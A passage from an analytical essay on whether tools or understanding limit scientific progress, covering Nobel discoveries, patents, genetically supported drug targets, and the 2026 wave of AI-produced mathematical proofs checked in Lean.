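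Some of the cases also fit his claim automatically, because the discovery was itself a new method or tool. Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, classifies 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries this way, including the electron microscope.

A discovery may require a tool and still be held up by something else. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) reports that about one in six major discoveries involved a lucky moment, and argues that new tools made most of this luck possible. Its examples include X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen discovered with a discharge tube in 1895, but physicists had already been using such tubes for decades. Arthur Goodspeed and William Jennings accidentally made an X-ray photograph in 1890, but realised what it was only after Röntgen announced his discovery.

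Another of its examples is the first planet found around a star like the Sun. Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz announced it in 1995, using a new spectrograph that measured how the planet's gravity moved the star back and forth. Canadian astronomers had been able to measure movements that small since the early 1980s, but they watched only about two dozen stars, and none had such a planet. In California, Geoffrey Marcy and Paul Butler had been collecting suitable data since 1987. They had analysed little of it, because they were short of computing power and expected giant planets to take years to circle their stars, as Jupiter does. Within about three months of the announcement, they found planets around two other stars in their own data. The new spectrograph helped Mayor and Queloz, but the Californians had mainly lacked a reason to search the data they already had.

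Krauss's sample contains only successes, so it cannot show how often new instruments lead to discoveries. Weber's aluminium cylinders, for example, were new and sensitive but found no gravitational waves. The historian of technology David Edgerton (2008) similarly writes that there is no history of invention, only histories of some inventions that later succeeded. The same selection affects Krauss's finding, in *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts*, that scientists later abandoned only 1% of the major discoveries, because prize committees and the writers of books about great scientists have good reason to leave out abandoned ideas.

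Krauss's broad definition of a tool causes a deeper problem. He excludes theoretical frameworks but includes calculus, algebra and modelling among his methods. About 5% of the Nobel discoveries involved no observation or experiment. One is Roger Penrose's 1965 proof that a star that collapses far enough into a black hole must end in a singularity, a point where the known laws break down. Krauss counts this as a discovery made with a mathematical method, but the proof also explains why the singularity forms, so the tool can't be clearly separated from the understanding. Leaving out the 5% would barely change his percentages. But since every theorist uses mathematics, no theoretical discovery could count against his claim.

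Physical instruments can incorporate understanding too. Krauss traces the ten tools that led to the most Nobel discoveries, and finds that their inventors were usually trying to fix a defect in an earlier tool rather than working from a theory. This describes their motives, but they could still use theory to build the tools. Charles Townes built the maser, the forerunner of the laser, in 1954 because he wanted shorter waves than existing devices could produce. The maser works by stimulated emission, in which light prompts an atom to give off more light of the same kind, an effect Einstein had derived in 1917.

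Krauss's own figures on cost suggest that ideas were sometimes the scarcer input. Most of the ten tools cost less than 1,000 dollars to develop, at 2025 prices. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a small sample of DNA millions of times, needed little more than a test tube, some reagents and a source of heat. Kary Mullis developed it in the 1980s, but biochemists had isolated a DNA-copying enzyme in the 1950s, and Kjell Kleppe and his colleagues had described much the same procedure in 1971. The short made-to-order pieces of DNA it requires were still scarce then, which explains part of the delay. They were no longer scarce by the early 1980s, and the main thing still missing was someone who saw what the method could be used for.

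### Patents and interdependent parts

Inventors mostly combine existing parts in new ways. *Science as a map in technological search* (Fleming and Sorenson, 2004) argues that science leads them more directly to useful combinations, helps them avoid hopeless ones and gives them a reason to continue when early attempts fail. This should matter most when parts are interdependent, meaning that the effect of changing one part depends on the others.

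A bow and its arrows are interdependent. A strong bow bends a thin arrow so much that it flies off course, while a weak bow cannot send a thick arrow far. Suppose these are the greatest distances at which an archer can reliably hit a target (the figures are invented):

| | Thin arrow | Thick arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Weak bow | 30 m | 22 m |
| Strong bow | 20 m | 45 m |

Suppose an archer starts with a weak bow and thin arrows, changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements. The archer will never get beyond 30 metres, because switching to a strong bow or thicker arrows alone makes things worse. Someone who understands why thin arrows go astray from a strong bow will know to try thicker ones after the first disappointing shot.

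The difference grows quickly with the number of parts. If a device has ten independent parts and each comes in two versions, an inventor can find the best design with 11 tests, one of the starting design and one of each change. If instead every part affects every other in an irregular way, an inventor without a theory may have to test all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

Fleming and Sorenson tested their argument on about 17,000 American patents granted in May and June 1990. They treated the patent office's narrow technical categories as parts, and used earlier patents to estimate how easily each part combined with others. A part that appeared in 100 earlier patents scored 0.8 if those patents combined it with 80 different parts, and 0.2 if they combined it with only 20. A patent's interdependence was the number of its parts divided by the sum of their scores. Two parts that combine easily, each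 scoring 0.8, give 2/(0.8 + 0.8) = 1.25, while two that each score 0.2 give 2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 5.

They measured each patent's usefulness by how often later patents cited it. Patents that drew on published science had the greatest advantage where interdependence was high. This would be expected if science saves inventors from searching blindly through combinations. It is hard to explain if citing science is only a sign of a rich company or a careful lawyer, since either should help just as much with simple parts.

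The measures are rough, though. A combination of parts may be rare because nobody wanted it, not because it was hard to make work. Inventors can cite a paper without using it. A paper may also contain measurements, like the Wrights' wind tunnel tables, rather than an explanation. The study is therefore better evidence for the value of published science than of understanding in the strict sense.

An explanation is not always necessary, even when the components of an invention strongly affect one another. Mittasch could not explain how the substances in his ammonia catalyst interacted, but he found a good mixture because his assistants could run thousands of small tests. A drug company cannot search this way with clinical trials because it cannot run thousands of them.

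### Drugs with genetic support

Most drugs work by changing the activity of a particular protein, called the target. Companies test a drug first on cells and animals and then on people, mainly for safety in phase I and for whether it works in phases II and III. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* puts the whole process at 10 to 15 years and more than two billion dollars. Success in animals is a poor predictor of success in patients. *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome* reports that 51% of phase II trials between 2005 and 2015 missed their main goal, although every drug that reaches human trials has already worked in some laboratory model of the disease.

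One reason is that the level of a substance may be correlated with a disease without affecting it. People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, so several companies developed drugs to raise it. Pfizer stopped a trial of one, torcetrapib, in 2006 because more patients were dying with the drug than without it. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, but dalcetrapib and evacetrapib, which largely avoided that effect, did not prevent heart attacks either. In 2012 Voight and colleagues reported that people who inherit a gene variant that raises HDL have no fewer heart attacks than others.

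Inherited variants are useful evidence because people have them from conception, so the disease cannot have caused them. A variant that weakens a protein also resembles lifelong treatment with a drug that blocks the protein. People with a faulty copy of the gene PCSK9 have low LDL cholesterol and few heart attacks, and drugs that block the PCSK9 protein reached the market in 2015. But *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* calls PCSK9 an outlier, so this example is a poor guide to how much genetic evidence helps in general.

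Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, studied 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from an industry-wide database of drug projects added since 2000. They counted a pair as having genetic support if variants in the target's gene affected the same disease or a very similar trait, and 2,166 pairs met this definition. Pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to the market as pairs without it.

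Only about 10% of clinical programmes end in approval. Since about 7% of the pairs that reached phase I had genetic support, a ratio of 2.6 implies success rates of roughly 9% without support and 23% with it. On average, a company would need about eleven programmes per approved drug without genetic support, and a little over four with it.

The details suggest that knowledge of causes explains why genetic support helps. It helped least in phase I and most in phases II and III, which test whether a drug works. If genetic support were merely a sign of a well-run company, it should have helped more evenly across the phases. Its effect also grew with the researchers' confidence that they had identified the right gene. For diseases caused by a fault in a single gene, where there is least doubt about the gene, the ratio was 3.7. The size of a variant's effect on the disease made no significant difference,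 perhaps because a drug can change a protein's activity far more than a common variant does.

Successful drugs could have led geneticists to study their targets, which would reverse the direction of influence. *Human genetics as a model for target validation* considers this objection to an earlier study that found a ratio of about two. The ratio was still 1.8 when that study used only genome-wide scans. These scans search all the genes at once, so they depend little on what people already believe.

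A more important limitation is that most of the genetic evidence was found after the drug projects had started, so the developers could not have used it to choose those projects. Genome scans, for example, pointed to the target of statins only after doctors had been prescribing the drugs for years. The 2.6 therefore measures how much more often a drug succeeds when a genetic link exists, whether or not its developers knew about the link. It estimates how much knowing about the link would have helped someone choose between projects, but choosing by genetics in advance might work less well. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that for single-gene diseases, earlier genetic evidence did predict later successes.

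Genetic evidence is also much better for choosing among drug projects than for finding a drug from scratch. Minikel and colleagues counted 217 genes that genome scans had linked to type 2 diabetes before 2020. Only one of them was the target of a marketed drug and had no known link to a single-gene form of diabetes. Of 19 genes behind the single-gene forms, four were targets of marketed drugs.

A genetic link is only a partial explanation. It may show that a protein affects a disease without showing how, and the data that Minikel and colleagues used mostly lacked information on whether a drug should raise or lower the protein's activity. But researchers can use the link to predict what will happen if they interfere with the protein, which they could not do from the correlation between HDL and heart attacks. This partial understanding appears to more than double a drug's odds of success.

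### How companies found drugs of a new kind

Companies can also look for drugs by phenotypic screening, in which researchers try compounds on cells, tissues or animals and look for a useful effect, without first choosing a target. *Phenotypic Screening in C. elegans* gives the example of Paul Ehrlich, whose team made some 900 compounds, tested them on rabbits with syphilis, and found that number 606 worked. In target-based screening, researchers choose a protein they think matters in the disease and look for compounds that act on it. If understanding helps, target-based screening should produce more first-in-class drugs, meaning the first to work by a given mechanism.

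David Swinney and Jason Anthony published a count of such drugs in 2011, and Jörg Eder and colleagues published another in 2014 that came to the opposite conclusion. *Complementary Approaches to Existing Target Based Drug Discovery* gives the main figures.

| | Swinney and Anthony | Eder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years of approval | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
| First-in-class drugs | 75 | 113 |
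| Small molecules found through a known target | 17 | 45 |
| Small molecules found without one | 28 from phenotypic screening | 8 from phenotypic screening, 25 from known compounds |

Small molecules are ordinary chemical drugs such as aspirin. Most of the others were biologics, large molecules such as antibodies, which companies nearly always design for a known target. Eder and colleagues included 33 biologics among their 78 target-based drugs. Swinney and Anthony counted biologics separately, so the two totals for target-based drugs are not comparable.

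The longer period explains part of the disagreement about small molecules. Drugs found through a target took around 20 years to reach approval, and other drugs around 25, so work on those approved in 1999 began in the 1970s. Few human genes had been identified by then, and companies had few targets. Many projects that began with a target in the late 1980s and 1990s reached approval only after the period Swinney and Anthony studied.

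But the drop from 28 to 8 in the number of drugs from phenotypic screening must come from the definitions rather than the period, because the 15 years that Eder and colleagues studied include all ten of the earlier ones, and more years can only add drugs. They counted a drug as coming from phenotypic screening only if it was found by screening many compounds with no target in mind. Drugs that researchers made by improving a compound with a known effect, such as a natural substance, went into a separate group, which they called chemocentric. With the two groups combined, 33 small molecules were found without a target and 45 with one, a modest lead for targets and much smaller than 78 to 8.

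*Zebrafish small molecule screns* draws a stronger conclusion from the earlier count, noting that companies had put most of their money and attention into targets for two decades and still got fewer first-in-class drugs from them. But drugs take so long to develop that much of the money went into projects that had not yet finished, which weakens this objection to the value of understanding. Neither count includes failures, so neither can show which method succeeds more often per attempt.

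Phenotypic screening also requires some understanding, so the two methods don't divide neatly into one that uses understanding and one that doesn't. A phenotypic screen is useful only if the cells or animals resemble the disease, and somebody has to know that they do. For antibiotics this is easy, because the bacteria in the dish are the same ones that make people ill. *Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* describes how researchers in the most productive decades watched whether bacteria grew and usually worked out the mechanism later. Screening for depression drugs is harder, because no dish of cells resembles depression nearly as well.

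Knowing which protein to target is also not always enough to find a drug. Between 1995 and 2001, GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 large screens against proteins that bacteria need to survive, and found only five compounds worth developing. Many compounds that blocked a protein in a test tube could not get into a living bacterium, or did not stay there. An antibiotic has to both enter the bacterium and block the protein, and the company's researchers had no theory of how compounds enter. A screen on whole bacteria tests both together.

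### What an explanation saves

The value of an explanation depends partly on what a failed attempt costs. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p without the explanation and q with it, the explanation saves on average

c × (1/p − 1/q)

for each success. With the success rates of 9% and 23% from the drug data, it saves about seven attempts. If an attempt is a clinical programme costing 50 million dollars, that comes to roughly 340 million dollars. If it is a small catalyst test costing 50 dollars, it comes to 340 dollars, and nobody would pay a chemist for a year to save that. Interdependence matters because it lowers p. Where parts are independent, people can improve them one at a time and an explanation saves few attempts, but where they interact, it may save hundreds.

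The evidence for interdependence is more direct than the evidence for the cost of trials, because Fleming and Sorenson compared inventions within one sample. The evidence for cost comes from comparing antibiotics or catalysts with other drugs, which also differ in how well scientists understand them. No sample varied the cost of a test while keeping everything else the same. Still, the arithmetic holds for any field in which an explanation improves the odds of success, and the drug data make it very likely that medicine is one.

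Krauss could fairly reply that the explanations in medicine came from a tool. Genome scans became practical only in the mid-2000s, with cheap chips that read hundreds of thousands of variants. But drug companies have been slow to use the results. Of the targets that companies had already taken into trials for some disease, Minikel and colleagues found 1,147 with a genetic link to at least one disease. For two thirds of these, no company had tried a drug against any of the linked diseases. Where genetic evidence did prompt a drug project, the first trial came an average of 13 years after the discovery of the link.

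## When machines produce results faster than people absorb them

Genome scans already produce results faster than drug companies act on them, and AI may bring the same imbalance to whole fields. If machines take over making discoveries, people will still have to check the results, adopt them and build on them. Mathematics is the best field for seeing whether these steps come to limit progress, because a proof needs no laboratory and AI firms published hundreds of proofs in the second half of 2026. But mathematicians had trouble absorbing some proofs long before then.

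### The four-colour theorem and the abc conjecture

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using more than a thousand hours of computer time. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They listed nearly two thousand arrangements of countries, at least one of which this map would have to contain. They then used a computer to show that if a map needing five colours contains any of these arrangements, it can be turned into a smaller map that also needs five. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

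Many mathematicians disliked this proof because working through all the cases does not show why four colours are enough. William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy came from people wanting to understand the proof, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check it, gave up, and wrote their own, which uses 633 arrangements and also needs a computer.

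Mathematicians have still built on the four-colour theorem. In 1993 Robertson, Seymour and Thomas used it to prove a case of Hadwiger's conjecture, which concerns colouring the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. They showed that removing one point from a smallest counterexample would leave a network that could be drawn flat with no crossing lines. By the theorem, four colours are enough for that network, and the removed point can have a fifth, so there is no counterexample. This proof relies only on the theorem being true, so mathematicians can use it without understanding why four colours are enough.

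Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University wrote his proof himself, and it has had much less influence. In 2012 he posted four papers, more than 500 pages in all, that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor for which a + b = c. Let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 27 = 32, r is 5 × 3 × 2 = 30, so c is slightly larger than r. The conjecture says that c is rarely much larger. For any ε above zero, only finitely many cases have

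c > r^(1 + ε).

Mochizuki's argument relies on a theory with its own vocabulary, which few other people have learned. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing it with him in Kyoto and concluded that one step had a serious gap. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood him. His own institute's journal published the papers in 2021, but most experts outside his circle remained unconvinced.

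People could check Appel and Haken's work by rerunning the computations or writing new ones, even if they didn't find it illuminating. They had to understand Mochizuki's work before they could check it, and the experts could not agree on who had understood it.

### What a formal check establishes

Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets people check a proof without understanding it. Someone writes the statement and every step of the argument in Lean, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is therefore unlikely to appear in another. OpenAI published ten results in August 2026 in a 249-page document, but a person checking them with Lean has to read only twelve formal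 statements, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

But someone must read those statements carefully. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. If the person who wrote it in Lean left out "positive", then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would be a counterexample, and Lean would accept a valid disproof of the misstated version.

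The formal proof may also differ from the one people read. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code still solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has not checked the argument that mathematicians read in the paper.

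Even when the statement is right and the paper matches the code, a formal check does not show why the result holds or whether it is new or important.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro. This average makes the model look more efficient than it was, because it covers only the results selected from about 4,000 attempted problems.

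About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, leaving 719, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that isn't an error rate, because nobody could have read all 722 in a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable and some to contain serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He worries most about the results without a Lean proof. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

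There seems to be no public count of how many of the manuscripts independent experts have since read or used, and individual reports vary widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten in Chile found that those he looked at cited other people's work better than before. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

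Mathematicians have absorbed some other machine-made results quickly. One of the August results combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, summarised the result on a public forum and, Scientific American reports, called it "creative and at the same time elementary". It probably helped that he already knew half of the ideas. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* notes that many of the October solutions combine ideas from distant branches of mathematics, so there may be nobody who knows both branches.

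People can also write the missing explanations. The start-up Axiom produces proofs in Lean, and mathematicians add an explanation for human readers. Peer-reviewed journals have accepted some of the resulting papers, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). OpenAI plans to pay for workshops on understanding its results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

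If a specialist needed two weeks to understand each of the 372 groups, the whole release would take one person about 15 years. That is a small fraction of the time available to the world's tens of thousands of mathematicians, but only a handful of them may have the right background for any particular result, and they have other work to do. The backlog would keep growing if firms published releases of this size every month.

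Experts may also disagree about what a machine has proved. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had shown that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private for about a month while they examined it. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee mainly checked whether the Lean version agreed with the claims in words, and that its assessments of some parts were very incomplete. OpenAI had described one part as a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics. Woit objects that it contains no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses. He is a hostile critic and had only looked through the manuscript. But Lean cannot settle this dispute, which is about whether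 the theorem is the one physicists wanted.

### A proof that nobody has read

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI firm Anthropic, announced that he and the firm's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge posted a four-page note and released the proof only as Lean code. Reading the code at one line every ten seconds, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take about 24 years.

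Programs checked the proof within a day. On 21 November the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the code proves the original Riemann hypothesis and uses no unproven assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all the arguments.

By coincidence, Alessandro Masullo had written a 900-page draft of a proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that they were still working through it after programs had verified Alpöge's proof. Checking was therefore much slower where it depended on people's understanding.

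Other people can use Alpöge's result without understanding it. His proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and many published theorems hold only if that is true. One concerns a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976. A computer tries a series of numbers, called bases, and any of them may reveal that n is not prime. Eric Bach later showed that, if the generalised hypothesis is true, n must be prime once it has passed the test for every base up to

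2 (ln n)².

For a number with around 100 digits, this is about 106,000 bases. Other methods can also prove that a number is prime, but anyone can now rely on this one, whether or not they know why the hypothesis holds.

In March 2026 Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, Pasten believes that a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics. The code may contain such ideas, but people cannot use them elsewhere until someone extracts them. Claude might be able to reuse them without human help, and mathematics could then continue to advance while mathematicians fell further behind.

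### More code but few more releases

Software developers have a similar problem, but they can rarely prove that a program does what its users need. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of new software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

The arithmetic of bottlenecks shows what could produce such a gap. Let s be the share of the work behind a release that used to go into coding. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, nothing else changes and releases rise by 30%, then

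1/1.3 = s/2.8 + (1 − s),

which gives s ≈ 0.36. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because 180% is the highest figure in the study and some of the extra code may have been of little value. The remaining 64% would also include far more than understanding, such as deciding what to build, testing it and waiting for approval.

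Review probably accounts for some of the gap. Faros AI, a company that sells tools for monitoring software teams, reported in 2025 that teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more changes into their programs but took 91% longer to review them. Reviewers have to understand a change to judge it properly, so part of the extra time may go into understanding. Another part is time spent waiting in a longer queue, which a firm could shorten by assigning more reviewers. Teams that adopted AI early may also differ from others in ways that affect both figures.

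A lack of understanding may do more damage later, when someone has to change the code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (Hao He and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that did not. The adopters produced much more code at first, but this gain soon faded. Their code remained more complex and drew more warnings from automatic checkers, and the statistical analysis attributed much of the later slowdown to these problems. Complex code is harder to understand and change safely, so we would expect such a slowdown if understanding were the limit. But the study did not measure how well the developers understood their code.

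Neither review nor understanding explains why downloads lagged behind releases, since a released program has already passed its developers' checks. Weak demand is a more likely explanation. People have limited time to try new software, and some of the programs that AI makes easy to write may appeal to few people.

### Learning from machines

Whether people can learn from machines is easier to study in games, where programs have long been stronger than people and everyone agrees on who won. The computational biologist Carter writes in *The Legibility Problem* that the best chess programs often play in ways people cannot fully understand. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2025) tested whether grandmasters could learn some of the chess knowledge encoded in one of these programs.

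AlphaZero, a neural network from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It represents each position as a long list of numbers. Researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that distinguished AlphaZero's choices from weaker alternatives. They kept the patterns that were unusual in human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then solved chess puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new puzzles than in the first set.

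The experiment had four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the puzzles. The grandmasters also received moves without an explanation in words. Their good choices in new positions show that they had learned something general, but not that they could say why it works. And because the team had selected ideas that a weaker program could learn, the experiment cannot show how much of AlphaZero's play humans are unable to learn.

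The evidence from Go covers many more people. Shin and colleagues used a program stronger than any person to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 (*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, 2023). The quality of play changed little for decades, then rose after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried in the same situation, and these new moves tended to be better than those made before AlphaGo's win. Choi and colleagues found that the improvement was greatest early in the game and among younger players (*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*).

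Openings are the easiest part of a game to memorise, so some of this may be operational knowledge. Go players also have an unusually good way to learn why a move works. They can change one stone on the screen and see within seconds how the program's evaluation changes, which is much more useful than seeing the move alone. Readers cannot query OpenAI's manuscripts in this way, although they could ask a publicly available model about them.

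Mario Krenn, a physicist at the University of Tübingen, has had to learn from machines in his own research. His programs design experiments with light, including some that no physicist had been able to find. According to Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, learning from these designs can be extremely challenging, and it usually takes weeks to understand the physics behind one. One success was a new way of entangling photons, which his group's program found in 2017. (Measurements on entangled particles are correlated in ways that ordinary physics cannot explain.)

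Krenn's group then changed the form of the answers. Their program Theseus, published in 2021, draws an experiment as a graph, with points for photon paths and lines for the sources of photon pairs. It removes every line it can without changing the result. Krenn and Champion report that people can usually understand these solutions at once. In one case they recognised why a design worked and extended it from the simplest kind of entanglement to more complicated kinds without a new search.

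This is one group's account of its own work, in a field where a graph can capture most of what matters. Still, it suggests that the group needed weeks of study partly because of how the program presented its answers. That study was also useful, because explaining one design led the group to a whole family of others.

### Stranded results or needless delay

Carter uses the term "legibility problem" for the danger that AI's scientific knowledge will become incompatible with human understanding. He fears that discoveries will sit unused in a mass of output that no laboratory or regulator can interpret. He proposes to build systems that explain findings to people, rather than to slow AI down.

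Carter goes too far in writing that nobody can deploy a discovery without interpreting it. Millions of people have taken his own example, the diabetes drug metformin, although researchers still do not fully know how it works. The same was true of aspirin before 1971. A machine could likewise identify a drug, whom it helps and what harm it may do without being able to explain how it works. Carter anticipates this objection by pointing out that metformin came out of a long series of human experiments. That is true, but people could also run trials of a drug that a machine had proposed.

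Carter names no discovery that has already been stranded. A possible case is GNoME, a DeepMind program that in 2023 predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them by then. But the main obstacles for the rest are making them and finding a reason to choose one over another. Explaining how GNoME arrived at its list would help only with the choice.

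Narayanan and Kapoor offer more data for their argument that AI could slow science. The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they cite, stayed constant or slowed. They compare using AI to write more papers with adding lanes to a highway when the delay comes from a toll booth. They also cite a review of more than 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19. Because of flawed methods, none produced a clinically useful tool. These examples show that output can grow without faster progress, but not that limited understanding was the cause, since better checking would have exposed the faulty methods.

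Their other argument does concern understanding. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that AI models will keep mistaken theories in use by predicting well enough that nobody looks for a better one. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe, for example, could keep their predictions accurate by adding more small circles to the planets' paths. This history supports the argument only in part. Johannes Kepler's tables of 1627, which put the Sun at the centre and gave the planets elliptical orbits, were far more accurate than the older ones, so comparing predictions would eventually have favoured the right theory, although adding small circles would never have led anyone to it.

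Careful human checking of AI-generated papers is also creating bottlenecks and making publication slower and more expensive, according to *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* raises the possibility, as a provocation, that some discoveries will need mathematics that an AI can communicate to other AIs but not explain to people, so trying to understand them would only slow progress. Its evidence is that cooperating programs sometimes drift away from human language, and it gives no example of a discovery that people delayed by trying to understand it.

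Chess provides better evidence for this side. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. But Carter writes that by 2017, when AlphaZero appeared, a human partner added nothing. Anyone who insisted on understanding each move before playing it would have lost more games. The Riemann proof also supports this side, because waiting for a person to read it would have delayed its confirmation by years.

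In both cases, the machine's result could be checked without relying on a person's judgment. Where no such check exists, people who skip the explanation may save time at first but lose it later. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, argues that theories people can understand help them find errors, extend an idea by analogy and know when it will fail. He also worries that institutions will train fewer researchers if AI can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years. Science would then have fewer people to help absorb machine-made results as those results multiplied.

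Secrecy could also slow absorption. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned in September that mathematicians now have a reason to hide promising ideas, because a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. According to GeekWeek, some are already afraid to publish even a summary of a talk about unfinished work. Nobody has yet measured how much this has reduced the exchange of ideas or the training of new mathematicians. In an October 2026 survey by the Martingale Foundation, however, 89% of doctoral students and 68% of academic staff expected AI to weaken their development as mathematicians.

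## How far testing can replace an explanation

Software can check every step of a mathematical proof, but nobody can test a drug on every future patient or a car on every future journey. Testers can only run many trials and estimate from the results how often the drug or car will fail. Medicine openly relies on such estimates, but the engineers who certify aircraft software concluded long ago that testing alone could not give them the assurance they needed.

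### Drugs that nobody can fully explain

Since 1938, American companies have had to show that new drugs are safe. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required them to show that new drugs also work. The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies, but not an explanation of how the drug works. If nobody knows, the company must say so in the official information for doctors.

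The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has usually asked for two successful trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work in one trial, it has only about a one in 1,600 chance of appearing to work in both. The agency may also accept one trial plus other evidence, such as evidence of how the drug works, so an explanation can replace some of the testing. Genetic support for a drug's target also improves the drug's chances in trials, but the law requires neither genetic support nor an explanation of how the drug works.

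Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues reported in 2012 that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target and that up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism. Even when a drug's targets are known, they may only partly explain how it works, as with general anaesthetics. Surgeons adopted ether within months of William Morton's public demonstration in Boston in 1846. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton found that anaesthetics that dissolve more readily in oil work at smaller doses. This suggested that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells, but in 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that they also block a protein with no membrane around it. Researchers have since identified several proteins in nerve cells that anaesthetics affect, but they still cannot explain how these effects together cause a loss of consciousness.

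Anaesthetists can work without this explanation because they see the effects of a dose within minutes and can adjust it or support the patient's breathing. Bainbridge and colleagues estimated in 2012 that deaths caused solely by anaesthesia had fallen from 357 per million anaesthetics before the 1970s to 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s. Better monitoring probably contributed, along with newer drugs and better training.

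The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania, and the FDA approved it in 1970. Researchers have proposed several enzymes as its target but haven't agreed on how it steadies mood. The effective dose is close to the poisonous one, so doctors measure the amount in the patient's blood. They also know that the kidneys, which remove lithium from the body, handle it much as they handle sodium. This lets them predict, without knowing what lithium does in the brain, that a patient who starts a low-salt diet may retain too much of it.

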